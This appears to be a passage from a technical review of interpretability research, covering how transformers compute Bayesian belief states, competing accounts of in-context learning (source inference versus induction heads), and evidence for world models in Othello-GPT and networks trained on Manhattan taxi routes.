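On the left side, the vector $v_j$ cannot depend on the current position $i$, so the attention weight must supply all the decay given by the power on the right. Each time the current position advances by one, the weight on any given past token must be multiplied by 0.55, whichever tokens the sequence contains. The vector $v_j$ must point in the same direction as $c(z_j)$, which for A is from the centre of the triangle to the A corner, so all As need parallel vectors wherever they occur. The embeddings must lie along the same lines, and the length of each $v_j$ must be inversely proportional to the weight that the next position gives it.

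The attention weights at each position must also add up to one, and the first position can attend only to itself. The following weights meet all these conditions for a factor of 0.55:

| Current position | Weight on 1st token | Weight on 2nd token | Weight on 3rd token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

With these weights, the first token's vector equals its shift $c$, every later token's vector is 2.22 times its shift, and the embeddings contribute nothing in the plane of the triangle. After three As, the head adds 0.30 + 0.25 × 2.22 + 0.45 × 2.22 ≈ 1.85 times the shift for A, the same sum calculated above. Other solutions exist, because an embedding can make up for a different weight on the current token.

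The trained network came close to this one. At $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, Piotrowski and colleagues found that the attention weights hardly depended on the tokens and decayed at the predicted rate. The output-value vectors formed three clusters at the corners of a triangle, while the embeddings lay near its centre. The weight from the second position to the first was much larger than the corresponding weights further along, and the first position's vector was correspondingly shorter. However, the embeddings at the first two positions lay along the predicted lines but pointed the opposite way, and the researchers could not explain why.

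The constrained beliefs form a fractal visibly different from that of the exact beliefs. The researchers looked for the constrained-belief fractal in the residual stream between the attention head and the MLP. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, to the activations from all inputs of up to ten tokens. They did not use regression to fit the activations to the expected shape, although they sometimes rotated the picture slightly to line it up with the theory. The resulting shape closely matched the predicted fractal, though Simplex says the match is not perfect.

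A triangle is two-dimensional, so a belief's position in it can be represented with two directions. At these settings, the top two directions hold 89 per cent of the variation after the attention head and 77 per cent at the final layer. At least a fifth of the variation at the final layer must therefore come from something other than the belief's position in the triangle.

### What is left for the MLP

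The final activations, after the MLP, match the exact belief geometry, so the MLP has to turn constrained beliefs into exact ones. In the example, this means moving 0.747 to 0.735 and 0.827 to 0.788 while leaving 0.600 unchanged. The closer a point is to a corner, the further the MLP moves it back.

No linear map could carry out a Bayesian belief update. *Dual Filter* (2025) points out that attention is a nonlinear predictor only because its weights depend on the data. If the weights were the same for every sequence, attention would be linear. The weights in the Mess3 network are nearly the same for every sequence, so the MLP carries out the nonlinear part of Bayes' rule.

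Piotrowski and colleagues describe the MLP's effect as a smooth warping that stretches some regions, compresses others and keeps distinct regions apart. They explain the attention circuit in detail, but for the MLP they specify only the input and output. They did not derive its weights or show how its neurons produce the warp.

### When the eigenvalue is negative

If $x$ is greater than ⅓, the factor $1-3x$ is negative and the shifts alternate in sign. At $x = 0.5$, the process changes state at every step. An A is evidence for the A-state when it arrives, but evidence against it one step later, because if the process was in the A-state, it has since left. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the same A changes the probability of the A-state by +0.267 on arrival, −0.133 one step later and +0.067 two steps later.

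A single head cannot produce this pattern, because attention weights are never negative and, within one head, an A always contributes a vector in the same direction. The embedding can supply the plus sign for the current token and the head can supply the minus sign for the previous token, but the head cannot then supply the plus sign for the token before that. Two heads can produce the pattern if their vectors for the same token point in opposite directions. In the simplest solution, one head attends to tokens an even number of steps back and the other to tokens an odd number of steps back.

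Piotrowski and colleagues found that one-head networks learned an incomplete belief geometry for such sources and predicted worse than two-head networks, whose geometry closely matched the exact one. A single head that handled a negative eigenvalue would have refuted the theory. The better predictions alone would be modest evidence, since an extra head might improve many networks simply by adding capacity. Stronger evidence comes from inside the two-head network, where the heads' vectors pointed towards opposite sides of the triangle and the difference between their contributions followed the predicted alternating decay.

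### What came from theory and what came from the weights

According to the paper's statement of contributions, Piotrowski discovered the algorithm in trained networks, and Riechers then developed the mathematics with him and Shai. An earlier workshop paper, *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, also reports finding how the intermediate fractals form and connecting that process to the updating equations. The researchers had also seen that the attention weights decayed roughly as $(1-3x)^n$ before they assumed that the head computes the constrained belief, so the theory explains the rate of decay after the fact.

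The theory revealed relations that nobody would have looked for in the weights alone. These include the link between the length of a value vector and an attention weight one position later, the direction of the embeddings, and why the sign of an eigenvalue should determine the number of heads. The theory also left little room for adjustment, because $x$ and $\alpha$ fix the whole constrained geometry. Still, all of this evidence comes from comparing predicted quantities with measured ones. An intervention would test the same claims more directly, for example by replacing one token's value vector with another's and checking whether the output follows the equation.

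The fit is close for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually worsens outside that range, although the overall structure stays similar. The fit may worsen because the constrained belief need not be a probability distribution. At $x = 0.15$, the sum stays inside the triangle for every sequence only if $\alpha$ lies between about 0.18 and 0.63. At the settings Shai and colleagues used in 2024, two As in a row would give the A-state a "probability" of 1.29. The two ranges may agree by coincidence, since the paper gives a single range for all values of $x$. The researchers leave the deviations to future work.

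A more basic limit is that the derivation covers only one layer and one family of sources. The version that Piotrowski and colleagues published at a machine learning conference in 2025 extends the work to deeper networks, in which later layers refine the first attention layer's output. The equation does not carry over to every source. In the Random-Random-XOR process, a single token gives some information about the current state when it arrives, namely which random bit may have come first. One step later that information is no use on its own, because the next random bit is equally likely to match or differ. The shift from every earlier token is then exactly zero, and a head that followed the equation would add nothing from the past. Yet two earlier tokens together can determine the next one. A sum of separate shifts cannot express this combined information, so a network that predicts this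 process must use a different computation.

### Other studies of attention and Bayesian updating

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* interprets a very similar network differently. It also trained a transformer with one layer and one head on a single three-state source. The network attended mainly to a few recent tokens, and a linear probe could recover those tokens from the activations after the attention step. The researchers then calculated the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens and found that it was almost identical to the network's output weights. They concluded that the network predicts from a finite window of tokens and does not track a belief.

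For many sources, these two readings describe the same computation. With a factor of 0.55, a token eight steps back keeps less than 1 per cent of its weight, so the constrained update is in practice a linear predictor over a short window. The constrained update is the more specific claim because $x$ and $\alpha$ determine its whole pattern, while a linear predictor over eight tokens has 72 adjustable weights.

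The readings give different predictions for sources that change state slowly. *Extracting Algorithms* gives an eigenvalue of 0.9 for a four-state source with the same transition entropy (how unpredictable the moves between states are) as its three-state source. If the three-state source has a similar eigenvalue, the constrained update would leave a token with 43 per cent of its weight after eight steps, which is hard to reconcile with attention to only a few recent tokens. Attention may decay faster than the eigenvalue implies when new tokens are informative enough to override old ones. Training networks on sources with a range of eigenvalues at a fixed $\alpha$ and measuring the decay would settle this.

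*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* found a different division of labour. Its networks read groups of three tokens in random order, one for a cause with two possible values and two for effects of that cause. Each effect matches the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three sets of symbols the group uses. At 0.8, one effect makes the matching value of the cause 80 per cent likely, and two effects that agree make it 94 per cent likely.

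In all 45 networks, only one of the two attention layers was useful, and its attention weights depended only on position, as in the Mess3 network. This layer roughly averaged the effects of the two tokens, so two tokens that agreed moved the result no further than one would have. After attention, the network therefore represented which value the evidence favoured, but not how much evidence there was.

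The size of the update came mostly from the final layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Each embedding also contains a part that identifies the variable, and these parts add up to zero across the three variables. The average of any two is therefore minus half of the third, so this part of the residual stream shrinks when the second effect arrives. The normalisation then enlarges the whole vector, including the component that carries the belief. When two effects agree, Bayes' rule requires the log-odds to double, which would happen if the vector's length before normalisation halved while its belief component stayed the same.

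For combinations that the researchers held out of training, the shrinkage was only 67 per cent as large as for the others, and the networks were correspondingly underconfident. Layer normalisation carries out part of the inference in these networks, although the constrained update for Mess3 and most simple descriptions of a transformer leave it out.

Deeper networks can come much closer to exact updating, even when the source changes between sequences. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained a nine-layer transformer on sequences of 20 observations. Each sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five tokens, and began with a header describing that model's probabilities. The uncertainty in the transformer's predictions differed from that of exact Bayesian predictions by an average of 0.000075 bits. On longer sequences,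 the difference rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 observations and 0.029 at 50.

Agarwal and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the network learned a recursive algorithm that works at any position because its error rose smoothly past the training length. The error at 50 observations is almost 400 times the error at 20. The network also has only nine layers, so information can pass through at most nine attention steps in a row, and the network cannot apply the update rule fifty times in sequence. It must combine evidence in a more parallel way, which the study does not identify.

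In its experiments, a network trained without attention in the top two layers was still accurate at 20 observations, with an error of 0.0016 bits, but at 50 its error reached 1.79 bits. Late attention therefore matters mainly for sequences longer than those in training. The researchers also fitted linear probes for the reader's uncertainty before and after each component, and the probes improved most across the MLPs. This is consistent with the Mess3 network, where attention gathers the evidence and the MLP turns it into an accurate belief.

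Agarwal and colleagues also compared architectures. Mamba, a recurrent design in which the input controls how the memory changes, had an error of 0.024 bits, against 0.049 for a transformer and 0.41 for an LSTM. The transformer with an error of 0.000075 bits had about as many weights as this one, so training details can affect the error far more than the choice between Mamba and a transformer did here.

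The paper describes the training target as the next token in one place and as the distribution over hidden states in another. If the networks were trained to predict the distribution over hidden states, the results show that a transformer can perform Bayesian updating when trained directly to do so, but they provide little evidence about whether next-token prediction alone leads a network to do the same.

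## Two explanations of in-context learning

A language model's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt, yet its predictions usually improve as the prompt grows. Researchers call this in-context learning and measure it in two ways. One is few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model completes a task correctly after seeing a few examples. The other is how much lower the next-token loss is late in a text than early on. Which parts of a network matter for in-context learning can depend on the measure used.

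The predictive account attributes in-context learning to the model inferring what kind of text the prompt is, while the circuit account attributes it to pairs of attention heads that find earlier patterns in the prompt and continue them.

### Inferring the source of a text

Training text comes from many sources, but a single document usually comes from only one. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, built a theory on this. In their model, each document has a hidden "concept" $\theta$ that sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which then generates the whole document. The concept is therefore a part of the hidden state that never changes within a document. A reader who doesn't know it has to average over the possibilities:

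$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta p(\text{next}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})$$

One of their prompts gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and ends with "Marie Curie was". Biographies tend to go from name to nationality, so the examples make a biography-like concept more probable, and "Polish" is the likely next word under that concept. Such evidence accumulates quickly. If each example is twice as likely under the right concept as under a rival, ten examples favour the right one by 1,024 to 1.

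However, a prompt can jump from "German" in one example to "Mahatma Gandhi" in the next, which a biography would not do. Such jumps can mislead the inference. Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor still converges on the best answer if the evidence within each example outweighs the possible error from the jumps. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding jumps.

They tested this on 1,000 artificial documents from a mixture of five hidden Markov models. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It did not rise when the training data contained only one concept, as the theory predicts, because there was no concept to infer. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from concepts outside the training data.

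The proof assumes a model that fits the training distribution perfectly, so it does not explain differences between real networks. In one setting, an LSTM answered 96 per cent of prompts correctly and a 16-layer transformer 85 per cent, although the LSTM had a slightly higher loss on held-out documents.

### Twenty-nine coins

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, set unusual prompts aside and asked what must happen on text that resembles the training data. The lowest possible loss on token $\ell$ is its entropy given all earlier tokens, $h_\ell$. If the statistics of the data do not depend on position, then

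$$h_{\ell+1} \le h_\ell$$

because extra context can't make an ideal predictor worse on average. Any network that reaches the minimum loss therefore has a loss that falls or stays level as the context grows, whatever its architecture. For repeated flips of one known coin it stays level. A long, gradual fall requires data with a longer memory, or a mixture of sources.

Their simplest mixture is a bag of $N$ coins, where coin $n$ lands heads with probability $n/(N+1)$. Each training sequence records repeated flips of one coin drawn at random from the bag. With 29 coins, the probabilities run from 1/30 to 29/30, and the middle coin is fair.

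Suppose the bag produces the fair coin. Before the first flip, an ideal reader gives heads a probability of one half, which is exactly right, so the expected loss is 1 bit. If the first flip lands heads, coins biased towards heads become more likely and the reader's probability of another head rises to 0.656. The expected loss on the second flip is then

$$-\tfrac12\log_2 0.656 - \tfrac12\log_2 0.344 \approx 1.073 \text{ bits}$$

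A first flip of tails has the same effect in the other direction. It takes several more flips before the reader begins to recognise the coin as roughly fair:

| Flips seen | Loss on the fair coin, bag of 3 | Loss on the fair coin, bag of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.020 | 1.073 |
| 2 | 1.031 | 1.092 |
| 3 | 1.038 | 1.094 |
| 4 | 1.042 | 1.089 |
| 10 | 1.046 | 1.056 |

With three coins, the loss peaks at about 1.047 bits after eight flips. The loss in both columns eventually returns to 1 bit. The temporary rise does not contradict the inequality above, which concerns the average over the whole bag. When the coin is biased, early flips usually shift the prediction toward its actual bias, and the resulting reduction in loss outweighs the rise for the fair coin.

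Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on such sequences, and the loss on the fair coin followed the predicted curves when each sequence began with a marker. Without the marker, the loss at the first few positions was not close to the prediction.

The theory also predicts how fast the average loss should fall. With a very large number of coins, an ideal reader who has seen $k$ heads in $\ell$ flips gives heads a probability of $(k+1)/(\ell+2)$. For a coin with bias $p$, the squared error of this estimate is about $p(1-p)/\ell$ on average. A small error $\delta$ adds about $\delta^2/2p(1-p)$ to the loss, measured in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The bias cancels out, which leaves

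$$\text{excess loss} \approx \frac{1}{2\ell} \text{ nats}$$

This is a power law in which doubling the context halves the remaining excess. With only a few coins, the reader eventually identifies the coin and the excess shrinks exponentially instead. The loss of large language models also falls as a power law over the context, but this is weak evidence that they infer sources. Riechers and colleagues point out that nested grammatical structure can produce a power law even when all the data come from one source.

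### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 that two-layer transformers contain induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size.

The mechanism takes two heads in different layers. Take the sequence "Mr Dursley met Mr", treating each word as one token. In the first of the two layers, a previous token head copies each token's identity one position forward. In the later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "Mr", with these copies:

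| Position | Token | Copied from the previous position | Matches "Mr"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr | nothing | no |
| 2 | Dursley | "Mr" | yes |
| 3 | met | "Dursley" | no |
| 4 | Mr | "met" | no |

The induction head therefore attends to position 2. Its output-value part copies the token there, which raises the score for "Dursley" as the next token. This procedure doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so Olsson and colleagues could identify induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens.

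"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with at least two layers, this difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads appeared during the same period, and the training loss curve had a bump there. One-layer models showed neither the jump nor the induction heads.

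The effect on individual predictions fits the mechanism. In the opening paragraph of a *Harry Potter* novel, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Either account could have predicted this mistake, since early evidence also misleads the reader for a while in the case of the fair coin.

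Stronger evidence came from ablation. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, ablation also reduced it, but the share due to induction heads was harder to establish because attention and MLP layers interact. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, and their evidence there was mainly the timing. They acknowledged that the bump might instead mark the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers, in which case induction heads and other useful mechanisms would appear together.

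"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also describes heads in a 40-layer model that did more than copy random sequences. When a sentence reappeared in another language, one of these heads attended to the corresponding words. These examples make it plausible that induction heads support more abstract learning, but there are too few of them to show how much.

### What later ablations found

A model cannot solve every task by copying from its prompt. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then gives Egypt for the model to complete. "Cairo" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to infer the task and supply the answer from what it learned in training.

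Function vector heads may do this. To find them, researchers record a head's average output on prompts for a task, then substitute it for the head's output on prompts with shuffled example answers. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head's output carries information about the task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters.

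The comparison is difficult because heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the top 2 per cent of function vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function vector heads reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, removing either type had about the same effect.

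In models above 345 million parameters, the difference in loss between early and late tokens depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. This explains much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, who had used this measure rather than few-shot accuracy. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also found that function vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks and induction heads eventually mattered more for later tokens. Models that reused layers or gained layers during training relied more on induction heads than the standard model did, so the balance also depends on architecture.

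Induction heads may still be important for learning the function vector mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads began as induction heads and changed later in training, but they found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

For tasks close to copying, the evidence for induction heads remains strong. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing all induction heads reduced two models to chance performance on artificial token sequences, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found that removing induction heads also impaired recall of items in order more than removing random heads did.

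Interventions during training have had mixed results. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), suppressing the formation of induction heads worsened the loss-based score, and encouraging it improved the score. But *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) found that mixing short repeated sequences into the training text made induction heads more active without consistently improving few-shot performance. Removing the most active induction heads harmed models trained only on natural text the most. The extra activity was apparently redundant, so how strongly a head copies is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it.

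### An abrupt change without attention heads

If the bump in training loss came specifically from induction heads, a network without attention should not show one. Riechers and colleagues tested a mixture of two artificial sources. In one, "Mr." is always followed by "Dursley", and in the other by "Wonka". The first name in a sequence reveals the source, so an ideal predictor would get every later name right.

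They trained a two-layer transformer and a GRU, a recurrent network that cannot form induction heads because it has no attention heads. Both changed abruptly during training and reached very similar losses at every position. The predictive account explains what the two networks have in common, because both had to learn to use the first name to identify the source. It does not explain why they learned this suddenly, because it describes only the ideal predictor at the end of training.

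The result makes a bump weaker evidence of induction heads, but it doesn't show that the bumps in language models had some other cause. The toy problem is also easier than the one induction heads solve. With only two possible names, a single attention layer could learn that an earlier "Wonka" makes "Wonka" likely after "Mr.", without matching any pattern. Simplex describes the loss curves as preliminary evidence of induction heads. Confirming that the transformer had them would require looking at its attention patterns.

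### Memorising and generalising

The predictive account also has a difficulty, because a network's behaviour can correspond to different sets of possible sources. A reader who knows that the bag holds only coins with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¾ gives heads a probability of 0.746 after ten heads in a row, and can never go above ¾. A reader who initially considers every bias equally likely gives 11/12, or 0.917. Both follow Bayes' rule but start from different priors. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call the first a memorising predictor and the second a generalising one.

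The memorising predictor does better on the training data, so a network that only minimised its loss should adopt it. Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of problem, including one like the coin problem but with more than two outcomes. The networks soon memorised when there were few training tasks and generalised when there were many. When the number of tasks was intermediate, they often generalised first and memorised later.

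The researchers explain this as a trade-off between fit and complexity. A memorising predictor has to store every training task, so they assume that a network starts with a preference against it, which training gradually overcomes. After $t$ training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

$$\eta = \gamma\,t^{\,1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K$$

where $\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss and $\Delta K$ is the penalty for its greater complexity. The model's output is then an average of the two predictors, with a weight of $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on memorising. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed the code and data that each predictor needs. They fitted only three numbers for each problem: $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and an exponent in the complexity penalty.

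The formula predicted the networks' outputs well, including under conditions left out of the fit. For linear regression, the average R-squared was 0.97. The formula also predicted that the time before a network switches to memorising grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and the experiments confirmed this over most of the tested range. Networks with wider MLPs memorised more readily, which the researchers describe as a weaker penalty on complexity.

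This makes the predictive account more accurate but more complicated, because the prior now depends on training time and network size as well as the structure of the data. The formula could work whether a network averages the outputs of two separate predictors or has a single mechanism that changed gradually. Telling the two apart would require looking at the circuits.

### Prompting and steering as shifts in one belief

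A prompt can also change which character a model imitates. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat this as evidence about a hidden persona. Steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations, should then act on the same belief. Their formula for the log-odds of the persona is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma\,n^{\,1-\alpha}$$

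where $b$ is the starting value, $m$ is the strength of steering and $n$ is the number of examples in the prompt. As an illustration, let $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=\tfrac12$. Without steering, the persona becomes more likely than not after 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces this to 16, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. The prompts contained up to 128 yes-or-no questions with the answers the persona would give. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's. The correlation for the number of examples needed to shift the model's behaviour was 0.97. This shift can be sudden, so one more example or slightly stronger steering can change the behaviour considerably.

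Bigelow and colleagues say that examples add evidence while steering changes the prior. The formula alone can't establish this distinction, because priors and evidence both add to the log-odds. They call steering a change of prior because it shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. In the fitted formula, each further example adds less than the one before, whereas in the simplest Bayesian model equally informative examples would each add the same amount.

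The additive pattern no longer held when steering was too strong, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Where steering worked, it usually worked in only one or a few layers. This suggests where to look for the mechanism, but the study does not identify the components that update the belief.

### Observations that only one account predicts

The coin experiment favours the predictive account because the loss on a fair coin depends on which other coins were in the training bag, and the description of an induction head does not include them. An induction head that only copied would also predict coin flips poorly, because they require intermediate probabilities. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit with moderate attention weights can do better by combining exact matches with shorter matches and an estimate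 that ignores the context. The circuit account can therefore explain how a transformer might produce intermediate probabilities, but the predictive account is needed to determine which probabilities are right for a given bag.

A theory that applies to every architecture cannot explain why one-layer transformers showed so little in-context learning in the experiments by Olsson and colleagues. The circuit account can, because an induction head needs information from a head in an earlier layer. The researchers tested this by letting each key include information from the previous token, which removes the need for the earlier head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. The circuit account has also led to a prediction about timing. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025)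 derived that the training time before an induction head appears in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length.

The two accounts differ most clearly on unfamiliar input. Riechers and colleagues note that low loss on the training data does not determine what a network does with sequences the training source could never produce. Suppose a researcher gave the two networks trained on Dursley and Wonka a text about "Mr. Bucket", a name that never followed "Mr." in training. A transformer with working induction heads should predict "Bucket" the next time "Mr." appears, while a transformer that had learned only the shortcut for two names should not. The predictive account does not imply a prediction for either transformer or for the GRU, even though all three could have the same training loss.

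## Whether an encoded world state drives the output

Unfamiliar input is also a hard test of the idea that a network tracks the state of a world, such as the position on a game board or a driver's place on a street map. Researchers often say such a network has a "world model", which can mean three things. The state is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations. It is causally used if changing the encoded state changes the output in the way the new state requires. The network is behaviourally consistent if it acts as though it tracked the state in all situations, including ones that are rare or absent in its training data.

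In board games and on street maps, the moves so far completely determine the state. An ideal reader's belief state therefore puts all its probability on one position, and the difficulty is working out which one.

### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so reconstructing the board from a list of moves takes some work.

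Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue such lists. Each playable square was represented by an arbitrary token, and the network never received the rules or a picture of the board. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. To check that it had not just memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent.

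They then looked for the board in the activations. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares had error rates of at least 20 per cent, not much better than the 27 per cent for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes had an error of only 1.7 per cent at the best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe may itself compute the board. However, nonlinear probes on the untrained network still had an error of at least 25 per cent, which partly answers this concern.

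Better evidence came from editing the network's encoding of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc, and repeated this at each later layer. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the network wrongly included or omitted an average of 0.12 moves per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, for which the network could not have memorised the right moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that editing one layer may not be enough because a transformer both builds and uses its representation over several layers.

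Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the board was linearly encoded after all. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, and it encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes for mine, yours and empty were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, while those for black, white and empty reached only 75 per cent. Working out a disc's colour from "mine" or "yours" also requires knowing whether the move number is odd or even. Combining the two is an exclusive-or operation, as in the Random-Random-XOR process, and a linear probe cannot perform it. The earlier linear probes therefore failed because the researchers had tested for colour instead of for mine and yours.

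With the right variable, editing became much simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc by adding a vector to the residual stream at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes similar findings for chess, where editing the encoded pieces shifted the predicted moves.

The board does not explain everything Othello-GPT does, however. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the whole board was correct and the first at which the predicted moves were. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board, even when they checked only the squares needed to make each move legal. Yet editing the board late in the game still changed the moves as expected. The researchers suggest that the network contains several circuits, including simpler ones for the endgame, when most of the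 remaining empty squares are legal moves.

### A board computed by local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two colleagues, examined how the network computes the board. One neuron in the second layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule doesn't check who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. It also applies only at this place on the board, although the same pattern can occur elsewhere.

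The network seems to predict moves in a similar way. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. In three of the later layers, the researchers found neurons that detected about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly, and each neuron promoted a single move. Switching off one such neuron typically lowered the probability of its move by only 1 or 2 percentage points, so many neurons contribute to each prediction. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a compact general algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only the collection of rules.

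This finding about circuits limits the predictive account. The editing experiments support the claim that the encoded board influences the choice of move, but they don't show that the encoded board always matches the true one. The local rules only approximate the rules of Othello, though together they work well enough on the random games used for training. In a position where too many of them fail, the encoded board will be wrong, and the true board will no longer predict the network's output. Finding such positions requires studying the circuit.

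Othello-GPT may use local rules because of its architecture rather than poor training. It has only eight layers, so it cannot carry out up to 60 updates in sequence and has to work out much of the board in parallel. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* therefore found it plausible that the network's method is close to the best possible for its architecture.

### Street maps and detours

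A network can predict legal moves almost perfectly without tracking the state of the game. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A model that always gives every column a probability of one seventh contains no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because no column is full in nearly all of them.

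Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. Their approach resembles the definition of causal states, except that it considers only which continuations are possible and not how likely they are. It leads to two tests:

- The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state. It samples 30 continuations that the model could produce after one sequence and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above 1 per cent, and a single rejection counts as a failure.
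- The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and looks for the shortest continuations that are possible after one but not after the other. Recall is the share of these that the model also tells apart. Precision is the share of the differences found in the model's own continuations that are real.

The researchers applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi trips in Manhattan. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "east". The state was the current intersection and the destination. They trained one network on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one on random walks.

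| Training data | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Routes with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The current intersection was thus decodable from all three networks, but none consistently behaved as if it tracked that intersection. The random-walk network would have scored 1.00 for compression if the test had compared only the next turn. Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by that network's routes, and had to add streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

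The failures had practical consequences. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new trips. The researchers then replaced some of its turns with other legal turns, always leaving a possible route to the destination. This table gives the share of routes that remained valid:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
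|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 75% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

Sequences in the shortest-route data average about 40 tokens, so a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn should affect roughly a third of routes. About 30 per cent of the routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make this network fail.

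These tests are partly unfair to the two networks trained on efficient routes. An ideal predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it would score badly on distinction recall against the full street map. And after a forced wrong turn, the network is continuing a sequence that its training source could not have produced. The random-walk network's failure is stronger evidence because its training data included all kinds of legal turns.

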